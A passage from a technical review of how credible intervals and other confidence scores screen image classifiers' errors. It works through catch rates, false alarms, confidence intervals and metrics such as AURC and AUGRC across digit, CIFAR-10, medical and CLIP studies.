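for some cutoff t and some λ between 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.5 both parts count equally, which is Chow's rule. At λ = 1 only the regret counts. The intermediate values separate cases that the mean cannot. If all sampled networks give each of two classes 0.5, A is 0.5 and E is 0. If half of them give 0.95 and half give 0.05, A is 0.05 and E is 0.45. Both images have an implied error chance of 50%, but with λ at two thirds the first scores 0.17 and the second 0.32.

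The theorem assumes the true values of A and E are known, and current methods estimate them badly. Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods, including dropout, ensembles and a last-layer Laplace approximation. On most of their datasets, the true error risk and the true regret ranked the images in nearly the same order, so a single score was almost optimal. On two datasets the rankings clearly differed, but the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came a median of only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than its best single estimate. The weights were chosen on the test images, which favours the combination.

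## Errors caught and false alarms

A screening rule can accept a wrong answer or flag a correct one. To find out how often each happens, a tester takes labelled images that played no part in training, runs the classifier and the rule on each of them, and counts the results in a two-by-two table. Steinbrener and colleagues did this for the overlap rule, using 95% credible intervals and 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection:

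| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,609 | 297 | 9,906 |
| Wrong | 14 | 80 | 94 |
| Total | 9,623 | 377 | 10,000 |

### Five rates from four counts

| Rate | Definition | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Error catch rate | Flagged wrong answers / all wrong answers | 80 / 94 = 85% |
| False alarm rate | Flagged correct answers / all correct answers | 297 / 9,906 = 3.0% |
| Flag precision | Flagged wrong answers / all flagged answers | 80 / 377 = 21% |
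| Accepted error rate | Accepted wrong answers / all accepted answers | 14 / 9,623 = 0.15% |
| Share flagged | Flagged images / all images | 377 / 10,000 = 3.8% |

Without the screen, 0.94% of the answers were wrong. The screen would flag 377 digits for a reviewer, who would find 80 errors among them. The operator would use the other 9,623 answers, 14 of which would be wrong.

A catch rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, because a rule that flags every image catches every error. A rule that flags 30% of images at random catches about 30% of the errors and also flags about 30% of the correct answers. Flags help identify errors only if the catch rate is higher than the false alarm rate.

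Medical papers usually use "sensitivity" for the catch rate and "specificity" for the share of correct answers accepted, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Other names are less standard. *Beyond Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), a case study on COVID-19, defines a "confident precision rate" as the share of all correct predictions that the system marks as trustworthy. Despite its name, this is the specificity (97% for the digits), not the flag precision (21%). The paper also uses "flagged" for predictions that the system trusts.

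Ratios without counts can be hard to check. *Data-Driven Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification of PWR Crud-Induced Power Shift* (2024) sorts a network's predictions about a nuclear reactor into the same four groups, using a different uncertainty score. It concludes that the screen marked 63.5% of the incorrect predictions as uncertain and accepted 94.7% of the correct ones. Elsewhere it gives the first figure as 41.2%, but the same sentence puts the share of confident errors at 36.5%, which again implies 63.5%. One of the figures may have a different denominator. A reader with the four counts can calculate all five rates and resolve such discrepancies, and the Klagenfurt group did publish its counts.

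### The Klagenfurt experiments

The digit test above used LeNet, trained on 60,000 images, with 100 sampled networks per test image. For their second test, Steinbrener and colleagues used GoogLeNet, a much larger network, to sort photographs of fruit and vegetables into 11 classes. They collected 2,437 photographs from free online sources and split them at random into 1,952 for training and 485 for validation. They started with weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained the network further on the fruit and vegetables. With 100 passes per image, it classified 92.4% of the validation photographs correctly, compared with 90% for an ordinary GoogLeNet.

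Posch and Pilz had tested the rule a year earlier with 200 sampled networks per image. Their approximate posterior distribution let neighbouring weights in a layer vary together, whereas the one in the 2020 paper treated all weights as independent. They trained two versions of LeNet on the digits, with 100 and 250 units in the first fully connected layer, and a small network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on CIFAR-10. The counts from all these tests are:

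| Test | Credible level | Correct, accepted | Correct, flagged | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Steinbrener and colleagues | 95% | 9,609 | 297 | 14 | 80 |
| Digits, Posch and Pilz, 100 units | 95% | 9,668 | 262 | 14 | 56 |
| Digits, Posch and Pilz, 250 units | 95% | 9,587 | 352 | 8 | 53 |
| Fruit and vegetables | 95% | 331 | 117 | 1 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 5,894 | 2,074 | 403 | 1,629 |
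| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 5,281 | 2,687 | 250 | 1,782 |

They give these rates:

| Test | All answers wrong | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Flag precision | Accepted error rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Steinbrener and colleagues | 0.94% | 85% | 3.0% | 21% | 0.15% | 3.8% |
| Digits, 100 units | 0.70% | 80% | 2.6% | 18% | 0.14% | 3.2% |
| Digits, 250 units | 0.61% | 87% | 3.5% | 13% | 0.08% | 4.1% |
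| Fruit and vegetables | 7.6% | 97% | 26% | 24% | 0.30% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10, 95% level | 20.3% | 80% | 26% | 44% | 6.4% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, 99% level | 20.3% | 88% | 34% | 40% | 4.5% | 45% |

At the 95% level, the rule caught about the same share of errors on CIFAR-10 as on the digits, but its false alarm rate was roughly seven to ten times as high. To catch that share on these harder images, it had to flag more than a third of them. At both credible levels, most of the flagged answers were correct.

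The CIFAR-10 screen still missed many confident errors. At the 95% level, 403 of the 6,297 accepted answers were wrong, or 6.4%. The ResNet-18 that Gogulapati trained on the same collection, a larger ordinary network, had an error rate of 7.1% on all the images with no screen. The small network with the screen was therefore only slightly more accurate, and only on the 63% of images it accepted. Raising the level to 99% lowered the accepted error rate to 4.5%, but left 45% of the images for a reviewer. In this case, an operator would gain far more from a better classifier than from screening the weak one.

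The networks behind the three digit results all classified the same 10,000 test images, and all of them are likely to misclassify a badly written digit. The results are therefore not independent, and pooling them into 189 errors caught out of 225 would overstate the evidence. The results also vary from run to run. Steinbrener and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.85% for their digit network, or 85 errors, but counted 94 when they repeated the 100 passes to analyze the intervals.

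### "All but one"

The best-known result from these experiments, given in the abstract of the 2020 paper, is that with 95% credible intervals "all but one wrong classification result can be detected". This is correct for the fruit and vegetable photographs, where the rule flagged 36 of 37 wrong answers. The abstract does not mention the 117 false alarms, although the paper's text includes the caveat that the high catch rate comes with many uncertain but correct results. A reviewer would have had to check 153 of the 485 photographs to find the 36 errors.

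The statement also rests on only 37 errors. With so few, the catch rate on other photographs of the same kind could be quite different from 97%. An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, gives a range of values that are compatible with the count. If the true catch rate is p and errors are independent of each other, the probability of catching exactly k out of n errors is

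P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The lower end of the 95% interval is the catch rate at which a result as good as 36 of 37, or better, would have a probability of only 2.5%:

37 p³⁶ (1 − p) + p³⁷ = 0.025, so p = 0.858

The upper end is the catch rate at which a result as poor as 36 of 37, or worse, would have a probability of 2.5%:

1 − p³⁷ = 0.025, so p = 0.9993

The rule caught 36 of the 37 errors, and the interval for the share it catches runs from about 86% to 99.9%. At the lower end, the rule would miss one error in seven. Even if it had caught all 37, the lower end would have been only about 90.5%.

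"Exact" means the calculation uses the binomial probabilities themselves rather than a bell curve fitted to them. The bell-curve method takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives a range from 92% to 103%, even though a catch rate cannot exceed 100%. The exact binomial interval is a confidence interval that describes uncertainty about how well the screen works. The rule itself compares credible intervals, which describe uncertainty about the class probabilities for a single image.

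The same calculation gives a range for each of the other tests at the 95% level:

| Test | Errors caught | Exact 95% confidence interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Steinbrener and colleagues | 80 of 94 | 76% to 92% |
| Digits, 100 units | 56 of 70 | 69% to 89% |
| Digits, 250 units | 53 of 61 | 76% to 94% |
| Fruit and vegetables | 36 of 37 | 86% to 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,629 of 2,032 | 78% to 82% |

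Only the CIFAR-10 network made enough errors to determine the catch rate within a few percentage points. A more accurate classifier makes fewer errors on which to test the screen, so 10,000 digits can give a less precise catch rate than 10,000 harder pictures. Even the difference between 97% on the photographs and 85% on the digits could be due to chance. If the true catch rates were equal, a difference at least as unlikely as this one would occur about 7% of the time, by Fisher's exact test.

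The error rate among accepted answers may matter more to an operator who relies on them. One error in 332 accepted photographs is 0.3%, but the exact interval extends to about 1.7%.

None of these intervals accounts for differences between the test images and the images the system would process in use. The validation photographs came from the same online sources as the training photographs, and Steinbrener and colleagues chose pictures that each showed only one kind of fruit or vegetable. A camera above a supermarket scale would capture plastic bags, hands and mixed baskets. There was no third set of images, so the figures could be too favourable if the group used the validation results to choose any training settings.

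### The credible level as a control

Posch and Pilz treat the credible level as a setting to choose for each application, because raising it flags more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. On CIFAR-10, raising the level from 95% to 99% increased the catch rate from 80% to 88% and the false alarm rate from 26% to 34%.

In a seminar in November 2020, Posch and Pilz presented results at three levels for the digit network with 250 units:

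| Credible level | Errors caught, of 61 | False alarms, of 9,939 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 53 | 352 | 3.5% |
| 99% | 55 | 568 | 5.7% |
| 99.999% | 56 | 827 | 8.3% |

Raising the credible level from 95% to 99.999% caught three more errors but more than doubled the false alarms. The rule still missed five errors at the highest level. An interval calculated from 200 draws cannot extend beyond the smallest and largest draws, so the 99.999% intervals already covered almost the whole range. On average, that range contains only about 99% of the posterior distribution. Raising the level further would have barely widened the intervals without more draws. An operator who follows the advice to use a level close to 100% for self-driving cars therefore also needs to use more draws.

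As in Chow's rule, a higher level is worthwhile when the share of errors among the flags it adds, rather than among all flags, exceeds R/C, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed error.

| Change in level | Additional flags | Additional errors caught | Errors among the additional flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 95% to 99% | 766 | 153 | 20% |
| Digits, 95% to 99% | 218 | 2 | 0.9% |
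| Digits, 99% to 99.999% | 260 | 1 | 0.4% |

If missing an error is ten times as bad as doing an extra review, raising the level from 95% to 99% is worthwhile on CIFAR-10 but not on the digits. On the digits, the change would not quite be worthwhile even if a missed error were as bad as 100 extra reviews, though this estimate is very rough because it rests on only two additional errors. The flag precision of 13% at the 95% level doesn't show whether the change is worthwhile, because it averages over all the flags, including the easy ones.

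Many medical studies choose the cutoff that maximises Youden's index, which for a screen of this kind is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. They do this without considering the consequences of missed errors and false alarms. For example, *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* set a cutoff on the uncertainty of outlines that a network drew on spinal scans, using the maxima of the index from five rounds of internal validation. The screen then caught 84.3% of the unreliable outlines and flagged 20.4% of the reliable ones.

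The index has a hidden assumption about costs. Let ε be the share of all answers that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. The average cost per image is

εC(1 − c) + R[εc + (1 − ε)f]

where the square bracket is the share flagged. A one-point rise in c saves ε(C − R), and a one-point rise in f costs (1 − ε)R. These are equal only when R/C = ε, so the index gives the cheapest setting only if a review costs as much, relative to a missed error, as the classifier's error rate. For CIFAR-10 it is 0.54 at both credible levels and offers no reason to prefer either one. The costs do. With R/C at 0.10 the 99% level is cheaper, and with R/C at 0.30 the 95% level is.

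### The effect of the error rate

The catch rate is a share of the wrong answers and the false alarm rate is a share of the correct ones, so neither depends directly on how many answers are wrong. Flag precision does:

flag precision = εc / [εc + (1 − ε)f]

The table below applies the CIFAR-10 rates at the 95% level, rounded to c = 80% and f = 26%, to 10,000 images at four error rates.

| All answers wrong | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Flag precision | Accepted error rate |
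|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 2,080 | 43% | 6.3% |
| 7% | 560 | 140 | 2,418 | 19% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 2,574 | 3.0% | 0.27% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 2,597 | 0.3% | 0.03% |

When the classifier's error rate is 20%, nearly half of the flags are correct. At 1%, a reviewer checks 33 flagged images for every error found, and at 0.1% the number rises to more than 300. The accepted error rate also falls, mostly because the classifier makes fewer errors, so this measure makes the screen look better even as review becomes less productive. At an error rate of 0.1%, reviewing a quarter of the images prevents only eight errors per 10,000 images.

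The effect is easier to see with odds, which compare the number of errors with the number of correct answers. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by c/f:

odds of an error after a flag = [ε / (1 − ε)] × (c / f)

This multiplier is 28 for Steinbrener and colleagues' digits and 3.7 for the fruit and vegetables. For CIFAR-10, it is 3.1 at the 95% level and 2.6 at 99%. The test with the 97% catch rate therefore produced rather weak flags. Flag precision was similar on the photographs and the digits, at 24% and 21%, only because errors were eight times as common among the photographs.

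The rates of caught errors and false alarms may change with the classifier or the images. A better classifier may produce narrower intervals and so fewer false alarms, but its remaining errors may also be harder to catch. *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation* set an uncertainty cutoff that flagged 10% of the lung nodules in a screening trial. The same cutoff flagged 27% of the nodules in a set of clinical scans, so a hospital that had planned for 10% would have had almost three times the expected number of reviews. The flagged nodules in the clinical scans were still harder to classify than the accepted ones. Given one malignant and one benign nodule, the classifier gave the malignant one the higher risk 90% of the time among accepted nodules, but only 62% of the time among flagged ones.

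### Rates by class and by harm

The Klagenfurt tables count every error equally. That is reasonable for digits, where mistaking a 4 for a 9 is no worse than the reverse, but not for most medical uses. In this invented example, a classifier sorts 1,000 skin lesions (950 naevi and 50 melanomas) and makes 50 errors. The harm values come from the earlier example of referral costs.

| Error | Number | Flagged | Catch rate | Harm of each error |
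|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus classified as melanoma | 40 | 36 | 90% | 10 |
| Melanoma classified as naevus | 10 | 2 | 20% | 100 |
| Both | 50 | 38 | 76% | |

A report that gave only the overall catch rate of 76% would hide the fact that eight of the ten missed melanomas pass the screen. Weighting each error by its harm gives a more honest figure:

harm-weighted catch rate = (36 × 10 + 2 × 100) / (40 × 10 + 10 × 100) = 560 / 1,400 = 40%

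So although the screen catches 76% of the errors, it prevents only 40% of the harm they would cause if the operator used every answer.

In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) trained a Bayesian network on retinal photographs to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Of the four grades, they treated the lower two as safe and the upper two, which require treatment, as critical. Their main measure is the critical false negative rate, the share of accepted critical images that the network classifies as safe.

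In the invented example, the classifier recognises 40 of the 50 melanomas and misses 10. Suppose the screen flags eight of the recognised melanomas and two of the missed ones. It then accepts 32 recognised and eight missed melanomas, so the critical false negative rate is 8/40, or 20%. The rate without the screen is also 20% (10/50), so the classifier's answer is no more reliable for a patient with melanoma whose image the screen accepts.

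This problem especially affects rare classes. Toure and Stephens point out that a class probability that averages close to 0 has little room to vary, however much the networks' underlying scores differ. The interval for a rare but dangerous class can therefore lie close to 0, far below the interval for the predicted class, so the overlap rule accepts the prediction. A threshold rule, such as referring any image whose interval for melanoma reaches 0.10, can flag some of these images.

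Toure and Stephens propose scoring the uncertainty of each class separately, by dividing the variance of its probability by twice the mean. A standard deviation of 0.02 then counts 50 times as much for a class with a mean of 0.01 as for one with a mean of 0.50. They tested the scores on 39,970 photographs, divided into training, validation and test sets, with 30 draws per image. When they used the scores of the critical grades to decide which images to hold back, their measure of risk was 34.7% lower than with mutual information, a common score that combines the uncertainty about all classes in one number. The risk measure combines the critical false negative rates at different shares of images accepted.

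When an image can have several labels at once, a single catch rate for whole images does not show which labels are unreliable. In *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier that looks for four findings in each chest X-ray. One of their methods rejects an image only if the classifier is uncertain about all four. A confident "no" for an enlarged heart could therefore get an image accepted even if the answer about fluid in the lungs was doubtful.

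The findings also differed in frequency, from 9.7% of images for an enlarged heart to 1.6% for oedema (fluid in the lung tissue). A classifier that always answered "no oedema" would be wrong on only 1.6% of images but would miss every case. Aperstein and colleagues tried a separate rejection threshold for each finding, as well as a common one, to allow for such differences.

Reporting by class requires many more test images. The 37 errors on the fruit and vegetable photographs average about three per class. The smallest class, blueberry, had 26 validation photographs, so at the average error rate it would have produced two errors. If the rule caught both, the exact 95% confidence interval for its catch rate on blueberries would still run from 16% to 100%. A developer who cannot collect more images can combine classes with similar consequences, as Toure and Stephens did with their safe and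 critical grades.

### Newer networks

Posch and Pilz's paper appeared in a journal in 2021, but no published study seems to have tested the overlap rule on a current architecture. GoogLeNet, the largest network in the direct tests, dates from the mid-2010s. Researchers have since built Bayesian versions of far larger networks, including Kim's vision transformer with 305 million weights, so a lack of sampled networks does not explain the missing tests.

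*Combining Model and Parameter Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) cites the Klagenfurt work but uses a related test based on counting votes. It treats an answer as doubtful when fewer than 95 of 100 sampled networks choose the same class. The networks were clearly unsure in almost all of the errors the paper illustrates. The false alarm rate can't be estimated from a selection of errors, because it depends on how often the networks were also unsure about correct answers.

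The chest X-ray study is the most similar recent work. It used DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, and 122,830 images from four sources. One of its methods rejects a prediction when an interval around the class probability contains 0.5. This has the same form as the overlap rule because each finding has two possible answers. However, the intervals come from calibration on held-out images rather than from a posterior distribution over the weights, so the results cannot show how well credible intervals would have worked.

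*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, a recent paper on probability intervals, still uses the MNIST digits and calculates lower and upper probabilities for all ten classes. It also uses additional draws to check how much of the model's own distribution the intervals contain, and notes that this check does not guarantee anything about the observed labels.

A direct test on a newer network could use a ResNet-18 with random weights only in the last layer, where a thousand draws per image add little computation. Gogulapati's network made 708 errors on CIFAR-10, which would be enough to measure a catch rate of about 80% to within three percentage points. The same run would also provide the false alarm rate.

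## Credible intervals compared with simpler confidence scores

A test on a ResNet-18 would show how many errors the overlap rule catches, but not whether credible intervals are needed to catch them. An ordinary network already outputs a class probability for its answer, and an operator could flag the images with the lowest values. Credible intervals require many sampled networks, and the extra computation is justified only if the intervals catch more errors for the same number of flags. The Klagenfurt experiments do not show whether they do, because the published counts cover only the overlap rule.

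### Measures that cover every cutoff

A confidence score gives each image a number, and the operator flags every image whose number falls below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff catches more errors but also causes more false alarms. Which of two scores performs better can depend on the cutoff, so most researchers summarise performance over all cutoffs.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the error catch rate against the false alarm rate as the cutoff changes. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores give an area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An area below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than correct ones. Hirnschall's figures of 87% to 93% for interval width on payments are areas under this curve.

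The risk-coverage curve plots the accepted error rate against the share of images accepted, and the area under it is the AURC. Lower values are better. Both areas are easy to calculate for six invented images, sorted by confidence:

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Accepted error rate if the operator accepts this image and those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Correct | 0/1 = 0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | Correct | 0/2 = 0 |
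| 3 | 0.93 | Wrong | 1/3 = 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.85 | Correct | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.70 | Correct | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.55 | Wrong | 2/6 = 0.333 |

Two wrong answers and four correct ones make eight pairs. The error at 0.93 has a lower score than two of the correct answers, and the error at 0.55 has a lower score than all four. Six of the eight pairs are therefore ranked correctly, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.75. The AURC, the mean of the last column, is 0.186. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains, this estimates the expected accepted error rate if the share of accepted images were picked at random. Few operators choose the share that way. A clinic that can review 5% of its images, for example, needs only the part of the curve near 95% accepted.

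Suppose a more accurate classifier gets only one of the six images wrong, with the error ranked fourth. The AURC falls to (0.250 + 0.200 + 0.167)/6 = 0.103, but the area under the ROC curve also falls, to 3/5 = 0.60. Flagging the two images with the lowest confidence would catch one of the original classifier's two errors but miss the new classifier's only error. AURC improves because the classifier makes fewer mistakes, even though the confidence score is worse for finding them. This matters for Bayesian methods because averaging over sampled networks can change the answers as well as the scores.

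Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, identified another fault in AURC. A very confident error counts at almost every cutoff, including those where the operator accepts only a handful of images and one error makes up a large share of them. Among 10,000 images, an error ranked first adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking. Their replacement, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by all images instead of only the accepted ones, which reduces that ratio to two. If A is the area under the ROC curve and a is the share of answers that are correct,

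AUGRC = (1 − A) a (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

AUGRC is 0.111 for the original six images and 0.069 for the more accurate classifier. AUGRC still improves with accuracy, so the area under the ROC curve is needed to measure the ranking alone.

Replacing AURC with AUGRC changes the results of real comparisons. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a method that beat dropout entropy on both accuracy and ranking but had a worse AURC. The worse AURC came from a few very confident errors, out of 446, on images with ambiguous or incorrect labels. Switching to AUGRC also changed which three of 13 confidence scores performed best on five of six image datasets.

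### The rival scores

| Score | Flags an image when | Network passes | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | The top class has a low probability | 1 | None |
| Entropy | Several classes share the probability | 1, or N for an average | None |
| Mutual information | The sampled networks disagree | N | A way to sample networks |
| Distance in feature space | The image's features lie far from those of training images | 1 | Features of the training images |
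| Disagreement under altered copies | Cropping, flipping or brightening the image changes the output | 1 per copy | Alterations that should not matter |
| Trained error predictor | A separate model predicts an error | 1, plus the predictor | Labelled examples of right and wrong answers |

The entropy of a set of class probabilities is

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equal. Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual networks:

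MI = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

If every sampled network gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5, the entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy of the individual predictions are both 0.69, so their difference, the mutual information, is zero. If half the networks give the first class 0.95 and half give it 0.05, the entropy of the average is still 0.69, but each network's own entropy is 0.20, so the mutual information is 0.49. Mutual information therefore measures only disagreement between the networks, while the entropy of the average also rises when every network gives the two classes similar probabilities.

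Distance scores usually measure how far the image's features are from each class average, scaled by the spread of the training features (the Mahalanobis distance). These scores suit images unlike any in the training data, but they may be a poor choice for catching errors on familiar images. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that many methods better than softmax at detecting unfamiliar images are worse than softmax at separating right from wrong answers on familiar ones.

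Comparing predictions across altered copies of an image tests their sensitivity to changes in the input, rather than in the weights as dropout does. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which covers networks that outline structures such as blood vessels, treats the two methods as complementary. At thin vessels and boundaries, predictions for the copies often disagreed strongly even where the dropout passes differed only moderately.

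A trained error predictor learns from a record of the classifier's right and wrong answers. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2022), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, train a statistical model to predict the gap between the highest softmax probability and a target of 1 for correct answers or 0 for wrong ones, then use the prediction to correct the probability. On 125 datasets, mostly tables of measurements, their method had an average rank of 1.65 among eight methods by area under the ROC curve. The uncorrected highest softmax probability came next at 2.80. Two error predictors that were ordinary neural networks ranked far lower, at 5.71 and 5.97, so training a separate predictor doesn't guarantee an improvement.

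### The softmax baseline in early benchmarks

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) established the highest softmax probability as a baseline for comparing other confidence scores. On image datasets including MNIST and CIFAR-10, this score separated correct answers from wrong ones far better than chance, but the wrong answers still had high probabilities on average. An overconfident network can therefore tend to give correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, even though its answers with a probability of 0.95 are wrong much more often than one time in 20.

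Researchers then proposed many supposedly better scores, but tested them in separate fields with separate rules. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) put them into one benchmark. It covered the six image collections that Traub and colleagues later reused, along with altered and unfamiliar images. The benchmark separately scored the softmax output of one network, the average of 50 dropout passes and the mutual information across those passes. The plain softmax score performed best overall. Similarly, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt and colleagues, 2022) found that none of the scores it tested consistently beat softmax on medical images.

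These benchmarks are now several years old, and dropout is a crude approximation to the posterior distribution. But given their results, anyone proposing a method that needs more computation should show that it outperforms simpler scores.

### Chest radiographs: dropout against six passes

Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialUQ*, trained a DenseNet-121 to look for 14 findings in chest radiographs and tested it on 25,596 images from other patients. Their score measures the difference between the class probabilities for the whole image and the average for five crops (its four quarters and its centre, each enlarged to full size), so it needs six passes through the network.

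| Score | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Five-network ensemble, entropy of the average | 0.813 |
| Whole image compared with the average of five crops | 0.784 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.754 |
| 30 dropout passes | 0.664 |
| Five-network ensemble, variance | 0.658 |
| Variance across the five crops | 0.610 |
| Highest probability, one network | 0.401 |
| Entropy, one network | 0.177 |

The six-pass score beat dropout by 0.12 and took about 8 minutes for the whole test set, compared with 39 for dropout. However, Mahbub and colleagues defined a failure as an image whose Brier score was in the worst quarter. The Brier score is the average squared difference between an image's class probabilities and its true labels, so an image with poor probabilities can count as a failure even if every yes-or-no answer is correct. The 0.664 for dropout is therefore weak evidence of its error catch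 rate.

Single-network entropy, with an area of 0.177, is strongly informative in the wrong direction, although Mahbub and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Reversing its ranking would give 0.823, higher than the ensemble or the six-pass score, but an operator would need labelled images to discover that the ranking should be reversed. The reversed ranking also helps explain why a supervised combination of four scores reached 0.832, since the fitting procedure could give entropy a negative weight. Removing entropy from that combination lowered the area by 0.044, much more than removing any other score.

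Averaging five networks of the same design seems unlikely, by itself, to raise the result from 0.177 to 0.813. The researchers may have trained the ensemble differently or oriented its score differently, so its high result is weak evidence that averaging helps.

When the same researchers counted wrong answers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, the ranking changed. For three standard networks with accuracies of 79% to 82%, the highest softmax probability had an area of 0.913 to 0.923, compared with 0.641 to 0.717 for the six-pass score. Combining the two with other scores gave 0.917 to 0.937. Mahbub and colleagues blame the radiograph network's misleading probabilities on its training, which used smoothed labels and gave extra weight to rare findings. The ImageNet networks had ordinary training and one label per image, and a single pass was enough to screen well for their errors.

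### Averaging and spread

A Bayesian screen can improve on a single network in two ways. Averaging may give better class probabilities, and the spread may identify errors that the average misses. A tester could separate these effects by comparing the highest probability from one network with the highest averaged probability, then checking whether adding a measure of spread catches more errors than the average alone. Few studies report all of these steps.

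*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this comparison. Its network predicts three characteristics of gliomas, a group of brain tumours, from MRI scans: a mutation in the IDH gene, the loss of two chromosome arms (1p/19q co-deletion) and the tumour's grade. The network was trained on 1,466 patients and ran 30 dropout passes for each patient in the test set. The three scores below differ in whether they include the spread of predictions across those passes. Mutual information measures only the spread, the average entropy excludes it, and the entropy of the average prediction is the sum of the other two scores.

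| Prediction | Patients | Answers wrong | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 214 | 18% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 230 | 10% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Tumour grade | 235 | 29% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The last three columns give areas under the ROC curve. The spread alone found errors better than chance, but it did clearly worse than the average entropy on two of the tasks, and adding it to the average entropy improved the area by no more than 0.02 on any task. The AURC results for tumour grade were similar, at 0.12 for both entropy scores and 0.17 for mutual information. The tests were small, with fewer than 70 errors in each task, and the confidence intervals overlap. The network's 90% accuracy on co-deletion is only slightly better than the 89% a classifier would get by always answering "intact", because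 205 of the 230 patients had no co-deletion.

Replacing dropout with five separately trained networks made little difference, with areas of 0.72, 0.84 and 0.80 for the entropy of the average. The comparison did not include an ordinary single network, so it cannot show how much averaging contributed. But because the average entropy did so well, the entropy from one pass might have come close.

A comparison on CIFAR-10 also suggests that using several networks adds little. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) tested an ensemble of five ordinary networks against one network trained to represent several expert opinions in a single pass. The ensemble classified 92.55% of the images correctly and the single network 92.46%. The area under the precision-recall curve, used to measure error detection, was 99.32% for the ensemble and 99.18% for the single network. Scores this high are possible only if the cases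 to detect are correct answers rather than errors, and a random ranking would then score about 92.5%. The single network was not a plain softmax classifier, so this comparison shows only that a specially trained network can nearly match an ensemble with one pass instead of five.

Sampled networks can also all give the same wrong answer. *SECURE-AI* (2026) reports an extreme case with cough recordings rather than images. Across 20 dropout passes, the entropy of the averaged prediction was 0.451 for wrong answers and 0.571 for correct ones. Keeping only the more certain half of the answers therefore lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points. The paper attributes this to false positives on which the passes agreed. An overlap rule would accept such errors, and drawing more samples from the same distribution would not reveal them.

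### A Bayesian method for a large vision-language model

A vision-language model such as CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with a written description of each class. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, tested how well several scores detect CLIP's errors on 13 image collections. One of the scores comes from BayesVLM, which uses a Laplace approximation to model uncertainty in the match between image and text. Another comes from ViLU itself, an error predictor trained on the image, the predicted description and the alternatives. These are some of the areas under the ROC curve:

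| Image collection | Highest softmax probability | BayesVLM | ViLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.827 | 0.870 | 0.915 |
| Caltech101 | 0.881 | 0.940 | 0.967 |
| ImageNet | 0.808 | 0.815 | 0.895 |

BayesVLM beat the softmax score on all four, though only by 0.007 on ImageNet. The gain was larger on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images that CLIP classified with 36% accuracy, where the area rose from 0.641 to 0.743. On a collection of aircraft photographs, which CLIP classified with only 18% accuracy, BayesVLM did no better than the softmax score. These results are better evidence for Bayesian modelling than the dropout results are, but the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from better average probabilities or from the spread. A simpler method may achieve some of the gain without Bayesian modelling. Temperature scaling, which divides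 all the scores by one fitted constant before the softmax, raised the area on Caltech101 from 0.881 to 0.904 but made almost no difference on ImageNet.

ViLU's larger gains depend on labelled examples from the same collection. It overtook the softmax score with only about 2.5% of the ImageNet training data. But when Lafon and colleagues trained it on a large set of captioned web images and applied it to 12 other collections, most of the advantage disappeared. At a 95% true positive rate, the average false positive rate was 68.6% for ViLU and 70.5% for the softmax score. In their results, ViLU did worse than the softmax score on four of the 12 collections, including CIFAR-10, although they describe it as better on all 12. A hospital that trains such a predictor would probably need its own labelled errors.

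### Which studies tested the interval itself

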